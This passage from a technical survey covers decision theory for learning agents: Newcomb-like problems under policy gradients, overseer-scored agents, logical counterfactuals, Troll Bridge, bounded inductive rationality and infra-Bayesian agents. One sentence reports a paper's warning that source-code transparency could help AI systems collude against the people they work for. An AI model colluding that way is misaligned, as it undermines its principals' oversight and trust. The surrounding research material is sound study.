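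$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big( A_t \big(\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla \log P_\pi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\big) + \nabla r_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better the action taken is than the policy's average. The term with $\nabla \log \pi$ is the usual estimator. The other two terms account for how the transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and the rewards $r_\pi$ change with the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the reward term supplies the missing 10. But a developer can't tell from data collected under a single policy how the environment would respond to another, so they have to supply a model of the response or estimate one by varying the policy.

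| Method | Estimate in Newcomb's problem | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Usual policy gradient | −5 | Rewards under the current policy |
| Comparing shifted policies, old prediction kept | −5 | Rewards under each shifted policy |
| Comparing shifted policies, new prediction for each | +5 | A predictor that sees each shifted policy |
| Gradient with terms for the response | +5 | A model of how the environment depends on the policy |

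The guarantees for these methods require demanding conditions. Chen and Huang add a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward. They prove that their algorithm gets within $\epsilon$ of the best policy for this combined objective if the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, every state gets enough visits, and the bonus is strong relative to the environment's sensitivity. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many evaluations.

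The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. In Newcomb's problem, a bonus with weight 1 would make $p = 0.993$ the best policy for the combined objective, and a weight of 10 would make it $p = 0.62$.

Basu and colleagues prove convergence only to within a fixed distance of the optimum. For the class of environments they analyse most closely, with rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the remaining error can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, half the range of possible returns. Their method did better in experiments than this bound suggests. In a small grid world, it reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while a method that aims for stability stayed near 0. They note that this grid world is the only benchmark currently available for performative reinforcement learning.

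Smoothness matters because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a predictor fills the box whenever $p$ is above 1/2 and leaves it empty otherwise, a small change in $p$ on either side of the threshold doesn't affect the prediction, so even the full derivative is −5. Policies with $p$ just above 1/2 earn nearly 12.5, but no policy is best, because one closer to the threshold always earns slightly more.

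Timing is also a practical obstacle, because the drivers in the self-driving example might take months to notice a change in how the cars behave. A developer who compared two policies after a week would be testing both on drivers still used to the old policy, as in the second row of the table.

### Agents trained for an overseer's approval

In these examples the reward is the payoff itself. Often someone has to judge how well an agent did, and the judgement involves a decision theory as well. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, which may be a person or a program. The overseer wants the score to estimate a utility $U$ that depends on the state of the world. After action $a$, observation $o$ and any private information $e$, the overseer can compute either

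$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid e, a, o] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid e, do(a), o]$$

The left-hand expression is an ordinary conditional expectation, as in EDT. In the right-hand expression, $do(a)$ means setting the action from outside and counting only its effects, as in CDT. The agent also has to use one of the two theories when it predicts its score.

The decision theory that governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer looks at. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual million and thousand dollars and a predictor that is 90 percent accurate. If the overseer scores the agent by counting the money afterwards, the overseer's own decision theory makes no difference. An agent that follows EDT expects 900,000 dollars from one-boxing and 101,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. An agent that follows CDT expects 1,000 dollars more from two-boxing, so it takes both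 boxes.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the score depends on how the overseer calculates it. An overseer who uses EDT gives one-boxing 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. An overseer who uses CDT gives two-boxing 1,000 more than one-boxing. Because the action directly causes the score, EDT and CDT agree about which action will score higher, so the agent's choice doesn't depend on which of the two theories it uses.

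| What the overseer observes | Whose theory governs | Agent one-boxes if |
|---|---|---|
| The money | The agent's | The agent uses EDT |
| Only the action | The overseer's | The overseer uses EDT |

Oesterheld proves both results with the law of iterated expectations, which allows for an overseer who knows more than the agent. The proofs cover a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and leave out learning. Real overseers may use both kinds of evidence, in which case the designer would have to make the two theories agree.

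A designer who wants the agent to follow the overseer's decision theory should have the overseer assign scores before seeing any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. It also creates a problem for an overseer who accepts CDT. This overseer agrees that an agent that has one-boxed has probably won a million dollars, but giving that honest estimate as the score would train the agent to one-box, which the overseer considers irrational.

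Scoring actions with EDT isn't enough to encourage one-boxing when the predictor reads the policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, an overseer who knows $p$, the policy's probability of one-boxing, learns nothing more about the box from seeing the action. EDT and CDT then both score one-boxing at $10p$ and two-boxing at $5 + 10p$, so training on these scores leads to two-boxing. To encourage one-boxing, the overseer would have to score the policy as a whole, at $5 + 5p$.

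### Forgetting and copies

Standard training can find the right direction if the agent's own decisions include the ones that produce the environment's response. The simplest case involves forgetting. In the absent-minded driver problem, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at either whether it is the first. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. If the driver continues with probability $x$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

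$$4x(1-x) + x^2 = 4x - 3x^2$$

which is highest at $x = 2/3$.

Suppose the driver reasons causally at an exit, changing only the present choice and weighting each exit by its expected number of visits, which is 1 for the first exit and $x$ for the second. Leaving is worth $0 + 4x$. Continuing is worth $4(1-x) + x$ at the first exit and $x \cdot 1$ at the second, or $4 - 2x$ in all. The gain from continuing rather than leaving is $4 - 6x$, which equals the derivative of the expected payoff. It is zero at $x = 2/3$, so the driver has no reason to change.

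A policy is a CDT equilibrium if an agent that follows it and reasons by causal decision theory (CDT) never wants to change its action. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves in general that the CDT equilibria are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the expected payoff, which are the policies that no small permitted change improves to first order. Every optimal policy is therefore a CDT equilibrium.

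The same reasoning applies to a predictor that runs a copy of the agent. Suppose the copy one-boxes with probability $p_1$ and the real agent with probability $p_2$. The expected payoff is $10p_1 + 5(1-p_2)$, whose derivatives are 10 with respect to $p_1$ and −5 with respect to $p_2$. If the two share one policy, the derivatives add up to +5. The usual policy-gradient estimator would give this result if the training program recorded the copy's choice as one of the agent's own decisions and credited it with the final reward. The agent must be unable to tell whether it is the copy, since otherwise it could learn to one-box only as the copy and earn 15.

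*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a broader model in which parts of the environment follow policies that are functions of the agent's policy. A part is effectively a copy of the agent when it follows the same policy.

A CDT equilibrium can still be far from optimal. Suppose the predictor runs two copies of the agent and fills the box only if both one-box. An agent that one-boxes with probability $p$ then has an expected payoff of $10p^2 + 5(1-p)$, whose derivative is $20p - 5$. Gradient ascent that starts above $p = 1/4$ reaches one-boxing and earns 10, but from below 1/4 it reaches two-boxing and earns 5. Always two-boxing is a CDT equilibrium because changing one copy's choice wouldn't fill the box. An agent that follows EDT treats a change in its own choice as a change in every copy's, so it compares 10 with 5 and one-boxes.

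EDT has a similar weakness when the decisions are distinguishable. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives an example equivalent to one in which an agent makes two separate decisions and doesn't remember the first when making the second. Going right both times yields a payoff of 2, going left both times yields 1, and anything else yields 0. Going left both times is an equilibrium under either theory, because changing only one decision reduces the payoff to 0. Replacing the 2 with a larger number can make the shortfall arbitrarily large.

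*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that optimal policies are always EDT equilibria, and EDT equilibria are always CDT equilibria. The two kinds of equilibrium differ only when the agent can face the same situation more than once without knowing it, as the driver does. EDT equilibria and optimal policies coincide when there is only one kind of situation, as in the example with two copies. But finding an EDT equilibrium is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can find one in every case. Finding the optimal policy is also hard, even for a single agent.

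## Choosing under logical uncertainty: counterfactuals and bounded inductive rationality

The learners in the previous section find out an action's value by taking it. An agent that can reason about mathematics could instead work out the consequences in advance if its environment is a program it can read. Logical inductors, which are programs that meet the logical induction criterion, look like the right tool for this because they learn to predict patterns in the outputs of long computations, as Garrabrant and colleagues proved in *Logical Induction*. They also assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities.

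The agent's own choice is also the output of a computation. To compare its options, the agent has to consider what would happen if this computation returned a different output from the one it actually returns, which is a bit like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Soares and Fallenstein called such hypotheticals logical counterfactuals and hoped for a theory of them. Without one, an agent can have absurd beliefs about the options it rejects even if its beliefs about everything that happens are good.

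### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent knows its own source code and that of its environment. It spends some time trying to prove a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$ dollars, and if I take the 10, I get $y$ dollars". If it proves one with $x > y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

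This looks safe, but consider the following statement, $P$: "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing". By Löb's theorem, a theory such as Peano arithmetic that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$ itself. The agent's theory can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. Then the agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.
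2. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It does not take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Every step is valid, and $P$ is true, but only because the agent acts on it. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious counterfactual. Limiting the proof search doesn't reliably help, because spurious proofs can be short, and they don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either, because an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces this problem can apply the same reasoning to the case where it does.

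*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could also exploit the weakness by giving the agent such a proof. The standard defence is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. The agent's theory then can't rule out that the agent takes the 10, so the second half of $P$ no longer follows automatically.

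### Nothing corrects beliefs about an action nobody takes

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, described a version with learned beliefs in place of proofs. In round $n$ the agent's action $A_n$ is 5 or 10, and its utility is $U_n = A_n/10$, so the 10 is worth 1 and the 5 is worth 0.5. A logical inductor supplies the expectations, and the agent takes the 5 if

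$$\mathbb{E}_n[U_n \mid A_n = 5] > \mathbb{E}_n[U_n \mid A_n = 10]$$

A logical inductor's probabilities are prices in a market. The standard algorithm simulates many traders, each with a limited budget, and sets prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant imagines a trader who starts with most of the money and bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and separately that it will be 0 if the agent takes the 10. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The first bet proves accurate, and the second is void because the agent never takes the 10. The trader therefore loses nothing and can repeat the bets in every later round.

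The danger isn't confined to actions of probability exactly zero. A conditional expectation is a ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid A = 10] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[U \cdot \mathbf{1}(A = 10)]}{P(A = 10)}$$

If the agent takes the 10 with probability one in a million, an error of half a millionth in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.5, which is the whole difference between the two bills. *Musings on Exploration* notes that Kosoy's optimal estimators have the same weakness, because the error in a conditional estimate grows as the condition becomes less likely.

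It is disputed whether Garrabrant's example works exactly as he described. It is easy to prove that taking the 10 yields 10 dollars, and *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that once this proof appears, other traders can buy unlimited shares in the proved statement without risk and overwhelm the rich trader. The essay concludes that Garrabrant's argument is invalid, but suggests that the order in which proofs arrive might still steer any logical inductor towards either bill. Sam Eisenstat, replying to Garrabrant, also thought that a suitably modified inductor would take the 10, but he called the example an illustration. The cases of real interest are those in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, so no proof can correct it.

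Another reader suggested making the inductor believe that each action has some minimum probability. Eisenstat answered that this belief isn't enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

### Exploration, and environments that notice it

The obvious fix is therefore to make the agent explore. Garrabrant's modified agent takes any action whose probability has fallen below a small number $\varepsilon$, and otherwise compares expectations as before. The trader who bets against the 10 now loses money, and the agent eventually takes the 10 in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds.

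An agent that explores forever will eventually try every action, including ones too dangerous to try even once. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when already near the ground. One commenter replied that a large agent could learn mostly from simulations of smaller agents like itself, some of which had explored. The essay's author countered that the standard formulation still requires infinitely many exploration steps.

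Exploration also gives the agent two different reasons for the same action, and the environment may respond to them differently. Garrabrant's example changes the utility to

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\,P_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}$$

where $P_n(A_n = 5)$ is the inductor's own forecast that the agent will take the 5. An agent that nearly always takes the 5 gets about 0.105 a round, and one that nearly always takes the 10 gets about 0.01. But the inductor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so its forecast is the same whichever bill the agent then takes. The data always show the 10 ahead by 0.005. The agent learns to take the 10, much as the learners in the previous section learned to two-box.

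The Troll Bridge problem penalises exploration directly. In a simple version from *Passing Troll Bridge*, an agent gets a utility of 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses as an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. A simple reinforcement learner that starts with a low estimate for crossing tries it only when exploring and gets 0 every time, so it never learns that crossing deliberately is safe. If it starts with a high estimate, it crosses from the outset and keeps getting 1.

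Agents that reason logically do worse, because optimism doesn't help them. Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, credits all of the results to Eisenstat. In this version a safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10 and staying 0, and the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Let $Q$ be the statement "if I cross in this round, I get −10". The agent can reason:

1. Suppose that $Q$ is provable and that I cross anyway.
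2. I know that crossing gets −10 and staying gets 0, so I can't be crossing because it has the higher expected value.
3. Either I am exploring or my logic is inconsistent. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if $Q$ is provable, $Q$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $Q$ is provable.

From then on the agent refuses to cross except when exploring. The argument works equally well if the agent loses only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, so the refusal doesn't come from weighing risks. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 in each round, and then find this argument and stop.

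*Passing Troll Bridge* proposes blocking the argument by limiting how many shares a trader can move at once. The agent then may not believe $Q$ even when there is a proof of it, so step 2 fails. With the right trader in the initial market, the agent seems to learn to cross, but this depends on an unproved conjecture about gambling and on proofs arriving in an unbiased order. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky".

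In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects to weakening the agent's trust in proofs. A reasoner that ignores proofs offers free money to bettors, and he sees no principled reason to make an exception for the bridge problem. He would instead give the agent counterfactual expectations that it doesn't compute from its conditional probabilities. He argues that the two should agree in real situations, because a bettor could otherwise extract money from the agent. They may differ under the supposition that $Q$ is provable, where the agent could cross despite the proof. This also invalidates step 2, so the proof fails. Demski had not constructed a theory with these properties.

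*Musings on Exploration* argues instead that the test is unfair. An agent learns what causes what through randomised experiments, so nobody should expect it to do well in an environment that sabotages exactly those experiments. This seems right for the simple learner, but it is less convincing as a defence of an agent that has crossed safely a thousand times and then reasons that it should not cross.

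### Deciding from an earlier state of belief

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Suppose that a fair random bit $b$ is 0 or 1. The agent knows $b$. A much more powerful predictor does not, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. The utility is

$$U = \frac{A + 100\,b \cdot Q(A = 5 \mid b = 0)}{1000}$$

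where $Q$ is now the predictor's probability. The best policy is to take the 5 when $b = 0$ and the 10 when $b = 1$, which earns 0.005 and 0.110, or 0.0575 on average. But when $b = 0$ the prediction doesn't affect the agent's utility, and when $b = 1$ the agent can't change what it would have done otherwise. It learns to take the 10 in both cases and averages 0.01.

With ordinary probabilities, the agent could go back to its prior and use it to choose a whole policy. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later beliefs don't come from conditioning its earlier ones on new theorems.

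The inductor sets new prices at each stage of its computation, which theorists call a day. Its prices from some early day might serve instead, but *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* explains why the standard construction can't supply them. By day $n$ the inductor has considered only polynomially many sentences in $n$, but the agent may later face exponentially many questions about what to do in different situations. It's also impossible to compute only the price that matters, because a trader's bet on one sentence may depend on the price of any other.

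The essay fixes this problem by sorting sentences by length. A trader betting on a sentence may consult only the prices of sentences no longer than that one, and it keeps a separate budget for each length. The agent can then compute what an early inductor would have believed about any later question, using thinking time proportional to the question's length.

This makes a difference in a mathematical version of counterfactual mugging. Someone asks the agent for 10 dollars because the trillionth digit of pi is even, and says they would have paid it 100 dollars if the digit had been odd, provided it was disposed to pay the 10. The agent can't work out the digit in the time it takes to understand the question, so its early beliefs leave the answer uncertain and it pays. If the bet is instead on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell at once, and it keeps its money. The essay leaves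 several technical problems unsolved.

### A criterion that never mentions untaken actions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a criterion that refers only to rewards the agent actually received, and doesn't assign values to untaken actions. In each round $t$, the agent chooses an option $c_t$ from a finite set and states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

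The agent must not overestimate on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

This condition alone doesn't ensure good choices, since an agent could take the worst option every time and estimate its reward accurately. The other condition compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit or all neural networks of a certain size. In each round, a hypothesis $h$ recommends an option $h^c_t$ and promises a reward $h^e_t$. The agent rejects $h$ in a round if $h$ promises more than the agent expects to get, that is, if $h^e_t > e_t$.

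An agent that goes on rejecting a hypothesis needs evidence against it, and it gets this evidence by testing. A test set $M$ is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what $h$ recommended, and the record of $h$ on those tests is

$$R_T = \sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h^e_t)$$

Let $B$ be the set of rounds in which the agent rejects $h$. The agent covers $h$ if $B$ is finite, or if $R_T \to -\infty$ as $T$ runs through $B$. A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set.

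Each condition prevents the agent from satisfying the other trivially. An agent could avoid rejecting anything by always estimating 1, but then it would overestimate unless it earned 1. If it keeps its estimates low to avoid overestimating, it rejects many hypotheses and has to keep testing them until their records are bad enough.

Without promises, the agent could try out several policies and follow the one with the highest average reward, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that biased testing can mislead this rule. Suppose the agent chooses a number and receives it as its reward, from {0.2, 0.4} in odd rounds and {0.6, 0.9} in even rounds. If it tests "take the largest" only in odd rounds and "take the smallest" only in even rounds, the better policy averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. With promises, the agent instead checks the reward from each hypothesis against what that hypothesis promised.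 If "take the largest" promises exactly the largest number, the reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, however biased the tests are.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that follows. A hypothesis that promises more reward than it receives therefore runs out of money and stops winning.

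Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that none stays excluded forever. In the paper's example, hypothesis number $i$ receives

$$A(n,i) = \frac{1}{n\,i^2}$$

in round $n$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, while the amount paid out per round shrinks to zero.

Both conditions follow from the bookkeeping. No balance ever becomes negative, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which after a million rounds is about 24, or 0.000024 a round. If the agent rejects a hypothesis at that point, the hypothesis's balance is less than the reward it promised, and therefore below 1. The first hypothesis on the list will have received about 14.4 in allowance. If the agent is still rejecting it, that hypothesis must have fallen short of its promises by more than 13 in total, and this shortfall keeps growing for as long as the rejections continue.

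The list of hypotheses may be infinite, but the algorithm can add them gradually by paying hypothesis $i$ nothing until after round $i$. If each hypothesis takes time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, the auction takes time of order $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ grows without limit, but as slowly as the designer likes.

That small excess is unavoidable. If the agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting it without ever testing it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this happens in any sequence of problems where the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 infinitely often.

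In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the 10" promises a reward of 1 and is always right. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually reach 1, and to avoid overestimating, the agent has to take the 10 in nearly every round. The auction also has no separate exploration step for a troll to detect, because every round tests the winning hypothesis, but a troll could still punish the agent when a hypothesis with a short record wins.

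### A digit of pi, and an offer that refutes its own prediction

Suppose that one option pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Standard Bayesian decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, so it doesn't help an agent that can't do the calculation. The sensible choice for such an agent is the certain 0.6.

The new criterion doesn't constrain a single choice like this, so Oesterheld and colleagues turn the choice into a sequence. In round $t$, one option pays the $2^t$th binary digit of pi, and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. They assume the agent can't predict the digits better than chance. This seems true, but nobody has proved it.

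- The hypothesis "take the sure amount", promising $x_t$, always keeps its promise. The agent can reject it only finitely often, so its estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$.
- The hypothesis "take the digit", promising slightly less than 1/2, gets 1/2 on average whenever the agent tests it. Its record grows instead of falling, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least that promise. Since this holds for promises as close to 1/2 as one likes, the estimate must approach at least 1/2.
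- The agent therefore expects at least the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2, and because it may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average.

The only way to do so is to bet on the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and take the sure amount when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, this strategy earns 0.55 a round on average, compared with 0.5 for always betting on the digit and 0.45 for always taking the sure amount.

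In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option $a_0$ pays 1/2. Option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ on this problem, and 0 if it chooses $a_1$. Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical fact, including its own choice, and always chooses the option it knows pays more. If it knows that it will choose $a_0$, it knows that $a_1$ pays 1, so it chooses $a_1$. If it knows that it will choose $a_1$, it knows that $a_1$ pays 0, so it chooses $a_0$. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

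A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this difficulty. The hypothesis "take $a_0$" always delivers the 1/2 it promises, so the agent must come to earn at least 1/2 on average. Since taking $a_1$ always yields 0, the agent must choose $a_0$ with a frequency that approaches 1. A hypothesis that recommends $a_1$ and promises 1 outpromises the agent in every round, but each test of it yields 1 less than promised, and the agent can make the tests increasingly rare.

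No deterministic learner can make its regret vanish on this problem. Suppose it takes $a_0$ in a fraction $f$ of the rounds, earning $f/2$ per round on average. If the offer still depends on the learner's actual choices, "always $a_0$" would have earned 1/2 and "always $a_1$" would have earned $f$. At least one of these beats the learner by at least 1/4 per round on average. Randomising can solve this if nobody can predict the random choices, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rationality to depend on that.

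They also object to using regret as the criterion. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the learner one-boxes with probability $p$, one-boxing pays $\tfrac14 + \tfrac p2$ and two-boxing pays $\tfrac p4$ more. Always two-boxing has zero regret, so a learner that minimises regret chooses it, even though it earns only 1/4, the least of any policy. Always one-boxing earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4.

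### Guarantees

The reasoning in these examples generalises. Suppose that in each round the agent can quickly compute a number $L_t$ and identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it. Then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that can walk away.

This theorem also implies that the agent comes to one-box in Newcomb's problem, provided that the predictor foresees each actual choice. The hypothesis "one-box" then promises a reward of 3/4, and the agent receives that reward in every test. If the predictor tracked only how often the agent one-boxes, an agent that nearly always two-boxed would find that an occasional test of one-boxing yielded a reward of little more than 1/4, so the criterion would allow it to keep two-boxing. The versions of the problem in the previous section also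 differed in whether the predictor foresees an action or a policy.

A similar guarantee covers lotteries. If an option's payoffs are independent random draws whose means $\mu_t$ are quick to compute, the agent eventually earns at least the average of $\mu_t$. The result extends to payoffs that are fixed but look random, such as digits of pi, provided that no method within the agent's computing limits can select rounds in which the average payoff differs from the stated means. The condition must cover everything the agent can compute because the agent decides when to run its tests. If it could predict the digits, it could test a good hypothesis only when the digit was 0.

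### Agents that learn to play each other

When two such agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might get 0.6 if they both cooperate and 0.2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each player can then guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result showing that many outcomes are possible. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves by a fixed action, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, each agent gets at least its guaranteed amount in the limit, as long as its hypotheses include those that always recommend the same action.

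Two agents can learn to cooperate in nearly every round of this game, although each cares only about its reward in the present round. Learners that minimise regret end up defecting. In the proof, both agents estimate a reward of 0.5 and usually cooperate. In a small share of rounds, one agent tests every hypothesis that promises more than 0.5, and the other defects in those same rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 therefore receives only 0.2 in each test, which lowers its record by the difference, 0.7. Neither agent tests it in the ordinary rounds, where defecting would have earned 1.

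The agents therefore cooperate because their tests are unrepresentative, which the criterion allows. It equally allows mutual defection with just enough cooperation to lift both agents above 0.2, or a pattern in which one agent exploits the other. The theorem doesn't establish which of these would result if two developers built their agents separately, and its proof relies on choosing both agents together to produce the desired outcome.

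### What the criterion leaves open

The agent is also designed to consider only the current round's reward. If one option gives a reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, it learns to take the first, even if doing so removes every good option from later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different kind of auction, in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions, could let the agent optimise across rounds, but they don't develop the idea.

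The criterion also does not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes. A hypothesis that recommends a disastrous action and promises a reward of 1 can outpromise the agent forever, and the agent then has to keep testing it. In the theory, the disaster reduces the agent's reward by at most one point per test. The objection to exploration steps therefore applies here too.

All the guarantees hold only in the limit, which can be remote. With the allowance above, suppose that an established hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and the thousandth hypothesis on the list would earn 0.9. The thousandth must save more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes around $e^{500{,}000}$ rounds. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ would shorten the wait to about 60 billion rounds, but would let the agent overestimate by an average of up to 0.003 a round over the first million rounds. A designer with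 a short list of good hypotheses could do much better.

One clear advantage of the criterion over regret, as a candidate training objective, is that a program can compute the estimates, rewards and records from what happened, without deciding what reward an untaken action would have produced. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help build better practical systems. They also ask whether a stronger version could make the agent's estimates fit together logically, as a logical inductor's probabilities do. They conjecture that an agent meeting their criterion could be built by combining a logical inductor with randomised actions.

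Later work has mostly pursued the questions this approach avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returns to Bayesian agents but has them predict their own actions along with everything else, so they reason much as evidential decision theory recommends. A Bayesian agent can learn about other agents only if its prior gives some probability to their actual behaviour, which is hard to arrange when they are as complex as it is and are also modelling it. The paper proves that its agents meet this condition, but it relies on an idealised oracle, and the Solomonoff prior it aims to accommodate isn't computable.

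*Math for AI safety* (2026) considers agents that can read each other's source code. A simple design called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that its opponent will cooperate. Logical induction would let an agent hold a degree of confidence while it searches for a proof. The paper warns that this transparency could also help AI systems collude against the people they work for, and describes nearly all possible designs as unexplored.

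## Infra-Bayesian agents: optimising the worst case over sets of hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. Its guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20 percent of the time and that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by about 800,000 to one, and more tosses will only make the agent more certain of it. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and will lose 10 cents on average each time.

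A longer list would fix the problem with the coin, but some environments can't be on any list the agent can use. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed a theory for agents in such environments in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses describe only part of the world, and the agent judges each policy by the worst outcome that a hypothesis allows.

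### The grain of truth problem

If predicting an environment exactly takes more computation than an agent can do, the agent has no usable hypothesis that describes the environment exactly. This is normal when the environment contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. But a strategy that does well against everything in $H$ may itself lie outside $H$. Suppose $H$ contains every program that finishes within a thousand steps, and Alice works out her reply by running all of them. Her strategy then takes far more than a thousand steps, so if Bob uses the same class, none of his hypotheses describes her.

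Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the grain of truth problem in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. The problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe everyone's strategy comes from that class.

One proposed solution gives every player access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used these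 oracles to construct a suitable class, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues corrected and extended the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Their class contains every computable strategy and a best response to every reasonable prior over the class. Bayesian players who repeat a known game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by switching strategy. Players who don't know the game can also converge to one by using Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds a variant called a reflective universal inductor. The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate them ever more closely but can't compute how close it has come.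 Kosoy and Pathak still regard the search for a general and natural class as open.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism is designed for agents that can't describe their environment exactly. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be only that every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions over sequences with this property. It gives no probabilities for the remaining bits, so the agent's uncertainty about them is Knightian. Logical inductors can also learn partial patterns like this, but they only make forecasts, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has to act.

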